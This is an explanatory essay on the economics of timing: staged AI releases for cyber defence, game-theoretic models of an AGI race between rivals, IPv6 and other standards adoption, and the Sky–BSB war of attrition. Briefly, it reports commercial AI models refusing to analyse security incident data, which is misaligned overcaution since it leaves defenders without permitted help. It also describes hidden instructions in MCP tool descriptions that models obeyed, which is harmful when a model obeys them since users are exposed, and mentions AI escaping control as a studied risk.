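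The clause was still in force in September 2026. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had promised to develop the framework further. By then OpenAI had stopped one kind of training for two weeks on models meant for release, put its largest planned run of that training on hold, and begun monitoring that uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored work. On 1 September it rated its new model Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the first model to reach that level, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still referred readers to the 2025 version of the framework. These steps tightened OpenAI's safeguards while its rivals were releasing new models.

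### Giving defenders a head start

Companies can also release a model in stages, or to some people before others. In 2019 OpenAI waited 264 days after announcing GPT-2 before it published the largest version. In 2026 Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could look for security flaws in software. Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before the public could use the model.

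Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, model such a release as a race over each flaw. An attacker has to find the flaw and write a program to exploit it. A defender has to find it, write a repair, test it and ship it, and users then take about nine weeks to install it. Landolt and colleagues asked a panel of five simulated experts, all run on an AI model, to estimate the weekly chance of completing each step. For a single flaw, their estimates imply these average times:

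| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker ready (weeks) | Repair shipped (weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody; both sides use the older Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Both sides | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Defenders only | 11.7 | 10.2 |

Giving the better model to both attackers and defenders speeds up both but widens the attackers' lead from one and a half weeks to three. Giving it only to defenders puts them ahead. In the full model, the best policy for the Mythos release is to give only defenders access for 24 weeks, rather than release it publicly at once or keep it from everyone.

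The advantage of early access is more robust than the figure of 168 days. Early access remained the best choice in 95% of trials in which Landolt and colleagues varied the experts' estimates for this release. But the best period falls to about 12 weeks if one flaw is at stake instead of two, and it also depends on a cost of delay that they chose rather than measured. Their model includes only one AI company, which cares about defenders as well as its own costs. A rival about to offer a similar AI model would shorten the head start and raise the cost of delay.

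*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) focuses on attackers who can get a comparable model another way, by stealing one, buying access through an intermediary or downloading a foreign competitor's. Withholding a model delays only people without such alternatives, who may include small hospitals and volunteer programmers who need it for defence. Hugging Face's investigators ran into this problem after the break-in at the company, when commercial models refused to analyse the attack data because it looked like an attack. The investigators instead used a Chinese open-weight model on their own computers.

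A head start works only if defenders finish their repairs before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Nobody has measured how fast either side really works, but if defenders take two years on average and attackers three months, a one-year head start would succeed 11% of the time. Under Commey's illustrative baseline, in which defenders need about five months and attackers just over a year, a 168-day head start would succeed 58% of the time.

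Commey also compared four release policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate open release with safeguards came out best in 44% of them, giving defenders a head start in 31%, and permanent restriction in 18%. These shares change a lot when the range of assumptions changes, so they don't show which policy is right. Restricted access protects a company's income, so it may restrict a model for longer than is good for the public.

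### A wait that binds everyone

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. According to an October analysis in *Lawfare*, the result is a licensing system in practice, because the government also used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw two models for several weeks.

A delay that applies to every competitor can remove the reward for hurrying, as a minimum purchase date did for the hospitals. If neither chatbot company is allowed to release before week 12, they release together and each can expect half of the loyal customers. Each then loses $52 million instead of $62 million, and the expected cost of failures for the company that would have gone first falls from $63 million to $20 million.

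A 30-day wait would not do this in the example, because the racing companies already test for 5.4 weeks and 30 days is 4.3 weeks. If the government examined the model while the company was testing it, neither company would change its date unless the lead were worth more than about $29 million. The access could still be useful, because government testers might find something the company missed.

If waiting before release is voluntary, a company that refuses to wait gains the lead that the others give up. Foreign competitors may face no wait at all. Moonshot, based in Beijing, opened Kimi K3 to users on the day it announced the model and published the weights eleven days later.

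## A model of two rivals deciding whether to deploy an AI system that could harm everyone

In the chatbot example, each company counted only its own losses from a bad release. Some researchers fear that a far more capable system could escape its makers' control and harm everyone, including a rival that had held back. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even so large a danger does not slow both sides down, because whoever comes second suffers the disaster too. Tan builds on earlier work about the value of waiting.

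### What waiting is worth, and what a rival does to it

If an investment cannot be undone and its value is uncertain, waiting can be better than investing now, even when investing now would be profitable. An investor who waits can see whether the value rises or falls, and keeps the money if it falls. Economists call this the option value of waiting.

*Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2000; final version 2002) models firms deciding when to begin research on a patent whose value fluctuates randomly. Suppose that starting costs 10, research succeeds at a rate of 20% a year, the interest rate is 4%, and the patent's value has no trend but fluctuates by about 20% a year. Research then breaks even when the patent is worth 12, but a firm without a rival should wait until it is worth 24. At a value of 18, starting at once brings an expected profit of 5, but the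 option to wait is worth 5.6.

Adding a second firm removes most of the value of waiting. With the same numbers, Weeds's formulas imply that the first of two rivals starts research when the patent is worth 12.6, barely above break-even. The firms' expected profits are then equal, as the hospitals' were, at about 0.1 each. If research succeeded instantly, so that the first to start was sure to win, waiting would have no value.

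Rivalry can also make firms wait longer than a lone firm would. When research succeeds slowly, the first to start gains little and prompts the other to follow, so both may hold off to avoid setting off a race. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until somebody sprints. Tan's model is at the other extreme because the first to deploy wins nearly everything at once.

### Why the disaster cancels out

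Tan considers two rivals, such as the United States and China, that are each able to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people can. The game ends when one of them deploys. Five quantities determine what each side gets:

- V is the value of the system if it is safe.
- S is the share of that value that goes to the follower.
- I is the cost of deploying, which only the leader pays.
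- π is the probability that the system is safe.
- D is the loss that each side suffers if it is not.

The leader's and follower's expected payoffs are

L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

F = SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. If S is below one half, leading is better whenever V is above I ÷ (π(1 − 2S)), however large D is.

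If I = 10, S = 0, π = 0.8 and D = 500, leading is better than following when V is above 12.5. But the leader expects to gain from deploying only when V is above (I + (1 − π)D) ÷ ((1 − S)π) = 137.5. If V is 50, leading is worth −70 and following is worth −100, so each side would rather deploy at an expected loss than let the other deploy first. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds, here 12.5 to 137.5, the "suicide region".

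Doubling D to 1,000 leaves the lower threshold at 12.5 and raises the upper one to 262.5, so the region between them widens from 125 to 250. Tan's proof subtracts the upper threshold from the lower, which gives a negative width, but its conclusion that the region grows with D is correct.

Even a leader that refused to deploy at a loss would deploy earlier than is best for the two sides together, because it would ignore its rival's loss. With D back at 500, deployment is worthwhile for the two sides together only if V is above 262.5.

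### Trusting oneself more than the rival

If each developer thinks its own system would be safer, the risk of disaster no longer cancels out of the choice between going first and following. For a developer that puts the chance of its own system being safe at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7, following carries a 30% chance of disaster instead of 20%, so it is worth −150. Going first gains the developer a further 0.1 × 500 = 50, which Tan calls the saviour premium. With these numbers, it would rather deploy first even if the system had no value.

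The premium grows with D, so the developer most worried about disaster has the strongest reason to hurry. Both developers can reason this way at once, although they cannot both be safer than the other. Tan cites the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as examples, each of whom has justified competing partly by the danger of leaving the field to others.

Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI accident, would not slow the race by itself. If the accident only made people think a full disaster would be worse, it would raise D. A higher D leaves the comparison between leading and following unchanged or, with a saviour premium, favours going first even more.

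### If the rival would hold back

Tan contrasts the AI race with nuclear deterrence, in which a country that does not strike first can expect to be left alone. Waiting is then worth 0, and the smallest prize that would justify a first strike is (I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π, which rises with D. With the numbers above, it is 137.5, the same value at which deploying AI becomes profitable. The two cases differ only in what a player expects to happen if it waits. Tan assumes that the AI rival will deploy, which makes waiting worth −100. If the rival would also wait, waiting is worth 0, which is better than the −70 from deploying.

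In this example, V is 50. If both sides try to deploy, each has an even chance of being first.

| | Rival holds back | Rival tries to deploy |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −100 |
| Try to deploy | −70 | −85 |

This is a coordination game, in which each side does best to match the other, so both holding back is an equilibrium and so is a race. Under these payoffs, a side should hold back unless it thinks the rival is more than 82% likely to deploy. If D doubles, that threshold rises to 92%, so a worse disaster makes restraint easier, and a warning shot could help. A bigger prize makes restraint harder. When V is 120, a 25% chance that the rival will deploy is enough to justify deploying first.

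*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose careful or accelerated development. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B, and if either accelerates, both lose c. A careful country facing an accelerating one comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If (0.5 − x)(A − B) is less than c, it is a coordination game.

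Let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 0.3, so that the left side is 16. If both countries are careful, each expects 60. A country that accelerates alone expects 76 − c, which is more than 60 if c is 10 but less if c is 30. If the other country is already accelerating, c cancels out, as D does in Tan's model, and accelerating is always better. The two models therefore imply the same response to a racing rival, but Tan's does not cover a rival that is not racing.

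Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that earn ordinary returns from AI while they wait for AGI. If c is 10 and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, careful development becomes stable when it earns about 0.7 more per round than accelerating alone. Such an advantage seems unlikely, since the early release of ChatGPT brought OpenAI users and investment.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* answers a common objection to the comparison with nuclear weapons. The objection is that a country can build a bomb without using it, but building a superintelligent AI and using it are the same act, so deterrence would work only if the risk of disaster were well above 50%. The essay shows that the required risk depends on how bad disaster would be compared with how good winning would be. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk is enough to make both sides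 prefer a mutual halt to racing alone. The required risk reaches 50% only if the two are equal. In Tan's model with V at 50, deploying alone stops being worthwhile once the risk passes 7.3%, and the example uses a risk of 20%.

It is harder to say what real leaders would count as a win. One reader of the essay replied that the head of a state or company might see fast progress as the difference between dying of old age and living far longer. Winning would then be worth more to them, and the risk would have to be higher before they held back.

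Others have reached similar conclusions from different starting points. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. These assumptions might motivate a race, but the paper argues that they also make one extremely dangerous, because it could lead to war between great powers or to loss of control over the AI. It calls the situation a trust dilemma. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma and finds that adding risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

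### Whether holding back can last

Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe the moment before a race begins, whereas his model describes a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default. That assumes what is in dispute. His model's rule that safety improves with time, which his thresholds don't use, is a better defence of his conclusion.

In Tan's model, the probability that a system is safe after τ years of safety research is 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ is the speed of learning. If λ is 0.5, the probability reaches the 0.8 used in the example after 3.2 years and 0.96 after 6.4 years. With V still at 50, the leader's payoff from deploying after 6.4 years would be 18 instead of −70, so a developer without a rival would prefer to wait.

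Two rivals would find it hard to do the same. After about two more years of research, the probability of safety passes 0.927, and from then on deploying first is worthwhile even if the rival is holding back. Whoever comes second at that point faces an expected loss of 36, so each side would rather deploy slightly earlier, at a small loss. The other side can foresee this and move earlier still. As with the food vans that arrived at the football ground at 2 a.m., this reasoning moves deployment back to the present, when the leader loses 70.

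If neither rival will ever want to deploy alone, the coordination objection succeeds, and rational rivals need not race. The objection is weaker if both expect the technology to become safe enough to be worth deploying and expect the winner to take everything. Even then, the argument for racing requires each side to be confident that the other will follow the reasoning through every step. In the centipede game, which has the same backward logic, people usually passed on their first turn instead of ending the game. Real developers might hold back for much of the two years, though not necessarily all of it.

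### Making the leader pay

Private liability is the more familiar of Tan's two proposed remedies. A developer would hand over a large deposit before deploying and forfeit the money by deploying without an independent safety certificate. The developer has to pay in advance because a catastrophe might leave nobody to pay or collect. Tan calculates that a liability of 2D, or 1,000 in the example, would raise the leader's threshold to 262.5, the level at which deployment benefits the two sides combined.

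That sum seems larger than his scheme requires. His formula charges the liability only if the system turns out to be unsafe, which has a probability of 20%, but he describes a deposit that an uncertified developer loses whether or not anything goes wrong. A certain loss deters five times as much, so a deposit of 200 would have the same effect. When V is 50, a deposit of just over 30 would be enough to stop the race, because it would make leading worse than following.

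Liability shifts the region in which a leader deploys at a loss but does not remove it, contrary to Tan's claim. It raises both thresholds by the same amount, so a liability of 1,000 moves the region to between 262.5 and 387.5 and leaves its width at 125. A leader there still loses money, but the system's expected value now covers both sides' expected losses, so deploying early no longer harms them as a pair.

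Tan acknowledges that nobody could post a deposit of twice the cost of global ruin, and suggests the scheme mainly for disasters that people would survive. Enforcement is another problem because Tan's players are sovereign states. A government can demand deposits from companies under its control, but no authority above the United States and China can hold their money. The certificate would also require each side to let outsiders inspect its most valuable system.

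### Sharing the prize

The other remedy is to raise S, the follower's share. Tan draws on the "windfall clause", a proposed commitment by AI developers to share extreme profits. If the follower received exactly half of V, the leader would gain nothing extra and would bear the cost of deploying, so neither side would have a reason to hurry. This would also stop the unravelling described above, since coming second would no longer be worse.

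In the example, the suicide region disappears when the follower's share reaches 47.6%. At that share, the value at which leading beats following rises to 262.5, which is also the value at which leading turns a profit. A 25% share raises the value at which leading beats following only from 12.5 to 25. A 40% share raises it to 62.5, which would still be enough to stop a race when V is 50.

Today's AI companies share the market to some extent, and the best open-weight models trail closed ones by months. If the follower's share stayed this high with far more capable systems, Tan's race would be much milder. He expects that share to fall to almost nothing, because the first AGI would give its owner superiority in research, the economy and war.

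The same assumption makes a promise to share hard to believe. If the winner gained that much power, the loser would have no way to collect its 47.6%. The promise would be credible only if the winner had handed something over in advance, such as joint control of the system, or if the winner's advantage were smaller than Tan assumes.

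## The move to IPv6 and other shared standards: switching together too late or too early

A hospital would like to have the only scanner in town, but a telephone is useless if nobody else has one. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, studied products that become more useful to each user as more people use them, which economists call a network effect. Some of the gain is direct, since each new telephone owner is another person to call, and some is indirect, since shops stock more film and lenses for a popular kind of camera.

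When a better standard appears, a user who switches before or after the others loses touch with them, so each user's best time to switch depends on when the others do. Excess inertia means that a group switches later than is best for its members as a whole, and excess momentum means that it switches too early.

### Waiting for somebody else to start

The economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner analysed the problem in 1985. Suppose two companies exchange files in an old format, and each would gain 3 if both moved to a new one. A company that moves alone loses 5, and a company left alone on the old format loses 3. If both know this, either can safely move first, because the other would then gain 3 by following and lose 3 by staying. The argument works for any number of users with the same preferences, because each can count on the next to follow. The reasoning works backwards from the last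 decision, as in the centipede game, but here it leads to the outcome that everyone wants.

Farrell and Saloner found that this can fail when users don't know each other's preferences. Suppose each company knows only its own gain from a joint move and thinks the other's is equally likely to be anything between −10 and 10. Each can switch today or next month. A company whose partner has switched will follow if its own gain is above −3, so a company that starts today has a 65% chance of being followed and a 35% chance of losing the 8. On average, starting is worth the company's gain minus 2.8, which is 35% of 8.

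Waiting also has value, because the other company may start. In equilibrium, a company starts if its gain is above 4. At exactly 4, starting is worth 1.2, and so is waiting, since there is a 30% chance that the other company's gain is above 4. Two companies that would each gain 3 both wait, because starting is worth 0.2 to each and waiting is worth 0.9. Next month each sees that the other has not moved, and both keep the old format.

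Talking first would solve this case, since both would say they wanted to switch. But talking can also prevent a switch that would be good overall. Consider a switch that would gain one company 5 and lose its partner 1. If they don't talk, the company starts and the partner follows, for a joint gain of 4. If the partner first says it is opposed, the chance that it will follow falls to 30%. Starting is then worth 5 − 0.7 × 8 = −0.6 to the company, so neither switches.

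### Leaving the old users behind

Farrell and Saloner's *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986) added people who already own the old technology and cannot easily change. Suppose a thousand people a year buy a camera and keep it for good. The old kind is worth 1 a year to each owner for every thousand people who own one. After ten years, when it has ten thousand owners, a new camera appears that is worth 21 a year to each owner, however many people own it. Everyone discounts the future at 10% a year.

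A buyer in year 10 values the old camera at 200 if later buyers also choose it, and 100 of that comes from future growth in the number of owners. The new camera is worth 210, so this buyer and everyone afterwards takes it. The ten thousand existing owners each lose the 100 that growth would have brought them, while buyers in the first year of the switch gain at most 10 each. From the second year on, even people who buy the new camera are worse off than if everyone had stayed with the old one. This is excess momentum, which happens because no buyer counts the loss to the owners left behind.

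The same model can produce excess inertia. Suppose the old camera is worth a flat 10 a year, or 100 in total, and the new one is worth 0.9 a year for every thousand owners. The first buyers would get only 90 in total from the new camera even if everyone after them chose it, so they buy the old one. If everyone had switched, only buyers in the first thirteen months would have lost, and the gains to later buyers would have far outweighed their losses.

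Announcing a product before launch can change whether people adopt it. Suppose the old camera is again worth 1 a year per thousand owners, and the new one is worth nothing until two thousand people own it and 12 a year after that. If the new camera goes on sale without warning in year 10, the first buyer can expect at most 98 from it and at least 100 from the old one, so nobody buys it. If the maker announces it in year 8, the old camera has only eight thousand owners and is worth 80 to someone who buys it while everyone else waits. Waiting is worth 98, so each buyer does best to wait if the others do, and two thousand customers are ready on launch day. They would all have done better to ignore the announcement, because the old camera would have been worth at least 180 if everyone had kept buying it. In other cases an announcement helps, and Farrell and Saloner call the effect on welfare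 ambiguous.

Farrell and Saloner also studied two existing users who get chances to switch at random times. If going first means an initial loss but both would gain in the end, each may let its chances pass in the hope that the other will go first, as in a small war of attrition. They named this the penguin effect, after penguins that wait for another to enter the water in case there are predators. Fear of being left behind can instead make users rush to switch. Suppose both users would lose 1 a year by moving to the new standard together, but a user left alone on the old one would lose 10 a year. If each expects the other to switch at its first chance, each does best to do the same, and both end up worse off.

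Mason and Weeds (2000), in *Networks, Options and Preemption*, studied adoption when firms face both network effects and an advantage to going first. Their examples include early websites, whose owners benefited from each other's presence online while competing for the best addresses. A firm that races to adopt first does so too early. The firms also adopt together less often than would be best for them jointly, so network effects don't necessarily solve the problem of racing.

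### IPv6

Every device on the internet needs an address, a number that tells the network where to send data. IPv4, the version of the Internet Protocol in use since the early 1980s, has about 4.3 billion addresses. By 1990 the internet was doubling in size every year, and forecasters expected one important class of address blocks to run out in 1994. That year the Internet Engineering Task Force, the internet's technical standards body, settled on a successor, IPv6, which has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ addresses. It published the full specification in December 1998. Huston (2025), chief scientist at the Asia-Pacific address registry APNIC, recalls in *Whatever happened to IPv6?* that nobody in the early 1990s imagined the move could take more than five years.

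Twenty-eight years after that specification, the move is roughly half done. Google found that the share of its users reaching it over IPv6 touched 50% for the first time in March 2026. APNIC put worldwide IPv6 capability at 42% in April. According to APNIC Blog's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026), the figures probably differ because APNIC weights each country by its number of internet users. National figures vary widely. Brazil reached 60% in October 2026, while the American share hardly moved between 2019 and 2024.

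Websites may be further behind in moving to IPv6 than their owners realise. *Towards a Non-Binary View of IPv6 Adoption* (2025) examined the 100,000 most popular sites and found that visitors could reach 34,932 of them over IPv6. Only 10,308 of those worked fully over IPv6, because the rest loaded images, scripts or other parts from servers that supported only IPv4.

Networks gain little by adopting IPv6 first, because a device with only an IPv6 address cannot talk directly to one with only an IPv4 address. An early adopter must keep paying to run IPv4 until nearly everyone else has moved. Its customers notice no difference, since IPv6 is no faster and no more secure. APNIC Blog's *The IPv6 transition* (2024) describes how, in the early years, software writers, makers of operating systems and internet providers each had little reason to act before the others. When operating systems did add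 IPv6, their data had to cross IPv4 networks through improvised tunnels. One common method failed in 20 to 30% of attempts and another in about 40%, which damaged the reputation of IPv6 itself.

Newcomers face a different choice because they have no old network to protect. Established providers had already paid for IPv4 equipment and addresses, but the Indian mobile operator Jio, which opened in 2016, built largely on IPv6. In the camera example too, the people who gained were those who had not yet bought the old technology.

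### How waiting became cheap

The shortage of IPv4 addresses did not force a switch to IPv6, because network address translation lets many devices share one address, much as office staff share one telephone number with extensions. The central stock of IPv4 addresses ran out in early 2011, and APNIC's general supply ran out that April. By late 2024, some 20 billion devices were using about 3 billion addresses, or roughly seven devices per address. At that year's typical second-hand price of $35 an address, that is about $5 a device. A provider can install address sharing, unlike IPv6, without waiting for anyone else.

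Address sharing also weakened the reason to follow those who had moved to IPv6. In the file-format example, when a workaround removes the loss from being left on the old format, a company follows only if it gains from the new format itself. The chance of being followed then falls from 65% to 50%, and the gain a company needs before it will move first rises from 4 to 5.2.

IPv4 address prices show little sign of growing pressure to switch. Trade reports show them falling in the first half of 2026 and rising again in October. A 2024 projection on the APNIC Blog puts the end of the transition in late 2045 if the pace of recent years continues. Others doubt the transition will ever finish. *The Hidden Standards War* (Kuerbis and Mueller, 2019) examined the economic incentives of network operators, and Kuerbis concluded that people should stop assuming IPv6 will take over and plan for an internet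 that uses both protocols.

### The keyboard dispute

A long delay does not prove excess inertia, as a dispute about typewriters shows. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David argued that the QWERTY keyboard, designed in the 1870s, survived through accident and network effects. Offices bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, which gave new typists a reason to learn it. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936, and David cited US Navy experiments in which its greater speed repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days.

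In 1990 the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis found the Navy study badly designed and noted that Dvorak himself, then a naval officer, may have had a hand in it. Earle Strong's 1956 study for the US government had found that typists took about 28 days to regain their old speed on a Dvorak keyboard, and that extra practice on QWERTY worked at least as well as retraining. Dvorak's supporters have accused Strong of bias. In other tests that Liebowitz and Margolis reviewed, the Dvorak keyboard's advantage was only a few per cent.

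Whether QWERTY is worth regretting depends on the size of that advantage. A typist who works at half speed for 28 days while retraining, and is then 4% faster, needs 350 working days to make up the lost 14. Some typists would think that worthwhile, but many would not. David may still be right that early accidents can settle a standard, but QWERTY is a weak example of such an accident doing much harm.

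The same test applies to IPv6, and the evidence on how much harm the delay does is mixed. The APNIC Blog's 2024 article argues that unique addresses matter less than they used to. Browsers now find websites by name, and one address can serve thousands of sites. On that view, many networks have rationally declined an upgrade that would bring them little benefit.

Other users do lose from the delay. Address sharing makes it harder for two home computers to connect without a company's server in between, and a website that blocks an attacker may also block strangers who share the attacker's address. *Google adds single-stack IPv6 to Kubernetes Engine* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that large AI computing clusters can use up their available private IPv4 addresses before they run short of processors or power. The internet has certainly moved to IPv6 later than its engineers planned, but it is much less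 clear whether it has moved too late for its users as a whole.

### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, spread much faster than IPv6. Anthropic published it in November 2024 as a standard way to connect AI models to tools and data, such as a calendar or a company's files. Without a common standard, connecting five AI applications to a hundred tools takes 500 separate connectors. A shared standard reduces that to 105 pieces of software, one for each application and each tool. OpenAI announced support in March 2025, Google in April and Microsoft in May, although all three compete with Anthropic.

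Security researchers were finding flaws at the same time. In April Invariant Labs showed that a tool's description could contain instructions that the AI model would obey but the user would not see. In June the software company Asana took its MCP service offline for nearly two weeks after finding a bug that could have exposed some customers' data to other customers. In July the security firm JFrog reported that a flaw in a connector with more than 400,000 downloads could let a malicious server run commands on a user's computer. The first version of MCP had no common way for a remote service to check who was connecting. A revision in March 2025 added one, and another in June tightened it.

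Adoption of a standard counts as excess momentum only if it harms the people left behind, or later users, more than it benefits the adopters. MCP left almost nobody behind, because there was no widely shared older standard to abandon. A company that added MCP could also keep its existing connectors, so its rivals' customers lost nothing. This also explains why adoption was fast, since no company had to accept the disadvantages of switching alone. Later users could have been harmed more if the early design had become as hard to change as a keyboard layout, but its maintainers revised it twice within eight months.

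The flaws had several causes. An AI model that reads untrusted text and can also reach private files is vulnerable under any standard, so waiting for a better protocol would not have removed that danger. Waiting a few months for the identity check would have avoided some of the weak early services, but there would have been no common standard in the meantime. Heavy use also exposed flaws that a slower start might have left undiscovered. Adoption in 2025 was fast and some companies were careless, much as some were with AI products, but the record does not show that adoption was too early. Showing that would require comparing the total losses from incidents with the value of the connections, and the incident reports do not estimate those losses.

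### What has broken deadlocks

The US Defense Department ran the ARPANET, the internet's predecessor, and required all of its few hundred computers to switch to the present family of protocols on 1 January 1983. In the months before, its managers turned off the old protocol for a day or two as a warning. Sweden moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right early on 3 September 1967, although voters had rejected the change by a wide margin in 1955. A gradual switch would have made no sense on the roads, and the government could order everyone to move at once.

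No single authority runs today's internet, but governments can still push for a switch to IPv6. China set targets for IPv6 and exceeded them. 宫 (2026), in *我国IPv6活跃用户数达8.69亿*, reports for the state news agency Xinhua that 77% of the country's internet users were active on IPv6 by December 2025. Six months later, IPv6 still carried only 35% of traffic, but its share had been growing faster than the number of users. Over the five years to December 2025, active users rose by 88%, while IPv6's share of traffic roughly quadrupled on mobile networks and grew about eightfold on fixed ones. Telecompaper's *Brazil achieves milestone as 60% of internet users adopt IPv6* credits Brazil's progress to two decades of coordinated policy, investment and training.

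A mandate also forces people who would be better off staying to move. In the file-format example, gains and losses are equally likely, so an order to switch would be worth nothing on average. Letting the two companies decide for themselves is worth about 2 to the pair, even though both sometimes wait too long. An order makes sense when the authority has good reason to think most users would gain.

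A voluntary date can help by assuring each participant that others will move too. On World IPv6 Launch, 6 June 2012, large websites and internet providers permanently turned on IPv6 together. *WikIPedia* (2025), which traced 19 million IPv6 addresses in the records of edits to Wikipedia and its sister sites, calls the launch critical because almost no users' devices had IPv6 before then. But the date was not the only cause of IPv6's spread, since addresses had begun to run out in 2011 and new 4G mobile networks had made it cheaper to run both protocols. The share of Google's users on IPv6 passed 1% in October 2012 and took nearly another year to reach 2%.

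Committees offer another way to agree before anyone commits. In *Coordination Through Committees and Markets*, Farrell and Saloner (1988) compared them with a market in which one firm moves and hopes others will follow, and found that committees are slower but more likely to reach a common standard. The IPv6 committee agreed on the design by 1994 but could not make anybody install it.

In August 2026, 54% of 5.3 million measured web hosts supported both IPv4 and IPv6. CircleID's *IPv6 Growth Remains Concentrated Among Major Infrastructure Providers* attributes much of the increase to large hosting companies that switch IPv6 on for their customers. The owner of a small website then doesn't have to decide whether to go first.

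Converters let users of the two standards communicate. Before American television stations ended analogue broadcasting in June 2009, the government offered households $40 coupons for boxes that let old sets receive the digital signal. On the internet, similar converters let devices that have only IPv6 reach sites that have only IPv4, so a network can drop IPv4 internally before the rest of the world has switched.

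A converter's effect on timing depends on whom it protects. In the file-format example, if a converter halves the loss from switching alone, the gain needed to switch first falls from 4 to 2.3. If it also removes the loss from being left behind, the gain needed rises to 3.1, because a partner who loses nothing by staying is less likely to follow.

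## Sky against British Satellite Broadcasting: firms that lose money waiting for a rival to quit

In the summer of 1990, British viewers who wanted satellite television had to choose between two incompatible dishes, one for Sky Television and one for British Satellite Broadcasting (BSB). Many households bought neither, and both companies lost millions of pounds a week. Each hoped the other would give up first and leave it the whole market. Because the rent from winning this war of attrition is measured in money, it is possible to work out how much of it the companies' losses should use up.

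### What the fight costs on average

Suppose two firms each lose 1 a day while both stay in a market, and a firm left alone gains 100. A firm that quits stops losing but gains nothing. As with the student teams, the rival's chance of quitting must be just large enough to cover the cost of staying. In the equilibrium where both firms behave alike, each therefore quits at a rate of 1% a day.

The contest ends when either firm quits, so it ends at a rate of 2% a day and lasts 50 days on average. Over 50 days each firm loses 50, and together they lose 100, the full value of the market. Half of these contests end within 35 days, but about one in seven lasts more than 100 days, and in those even the winner loses more than it gains. Neither firm has made a mistake, because each day's chance of winning was worth that day's loss.

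The same reasoning gives a rule for firms that differ:

quitting rate = rival's daily loss ÷ rival's gain from being left alone.

If the market is worth 200 to firm A and 100 to firm B, then in equilibrium A has a 1% chance of quitting each day and B has a 0.5% chance. The firm with more to gain tends to quit sooner and wins one contest in three. Myatt (2005), in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, calls this equilibrium "quirky" and notes that Lewis Kornhauser, Ariel Rubinstein and Charles Wilson found it troubling and proposed that the weaker player should concede at once.

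### Many outcomes from the same numbers

In other equilibria, one firm may quit at the very start. *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* proves that only one of the two players can have a chance of doing so, though in this example that chance can be of any size. Suppose the market is again worth 100 to each firm, and B has a 40% chance of quitting on the first morning. If B stays, each firm then has a 1% chance of quitting each day. A can expect to gain 40 and B nothing, and their expected joint loss falls to 60. If B is certain to quit on the first morning, neither firm loses anything. The same costs and prize are therefore consistent with any expected joint loss from 0 to 100.

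Economists narrow the choice by assuming a small chance, say 1%, that a firm will never quit, perhaps because its owner is stubborn. The longer a firm stays, the more likely its rival thinks this is. Take firms A and B, for which the market is worth 200 and 100. If A quits at a rate of 1% a day, B would be convinced that A was stubborn if A were still there after 460 days. B quits at half that rate, so A would need 921 days to be convinced about B. But neither firm would give up on day 459 if it expected the other to give up on day 460, so the last day on which a firm that isn't stubborn might quit must be the same for both.

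B can only catch up if it is 90% likely to quit at the start. If it is still there afterwards, A thinks it 10% likely to be stubborn instead of 1%, and each firm becomes certain that the other is stubborn on day 460. If the initial chance of being stubborn is one in ten thousand instead of one in a hundred, B's chance of quitting at the start rises to 99%. A tiny doubt is therefore enough to reverse the odd result, and the firm with less to gain nearly always quits at once. If the two firms are identical, neither needs to catch up and the long fight remains. If only one of them could be stubborn, the other quits immediately, however small the chance.

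Myatt extended the argument to players who know what the prize is worth to themselves but not to their rival. He added three features to the game, one at a time: a small chance that a player is unable to quit, a rule that makes the winner pay for part of the time it had been prepared to fight, and a distant deadline after which chance decides the winner. Each leaves a single equilibrium. As the feature's effect shrinks, the player expected to be weaker almost always quits at once, even if it actually values the prize more.

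Suppose everyone believes that the market is worth 200 on average to A and 100 on average to B, with both values exponentially distributed, so that very high values are possible but increasingly rare. B quits at once, even in the one case out of three where it values the market more than A does. Firms therefore have a reason to spend money on looking strong. Myatt also points out that the model then fails to explain why real contests drag on, unless the two sides look nearly equal or the doubt is large enough that the weaker one leaves quickly instead of instantly.

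Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero (2026) reach a narrower conclusion in *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information*. They prove that the first two of Myatt's devices are mathematically equivalent, and find that these select a single equilibrium only if the prize's possible value has an upper limit. An exponential distribution has no such limit, so by their account either side could still win the contest in the last example, whereas Myatt's proof allows for unlimited values. The disagreement matters more to theorists choosing a formula than to anyone studying a business, since every real market has some maximum value.

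### Who leaves a shrinking market

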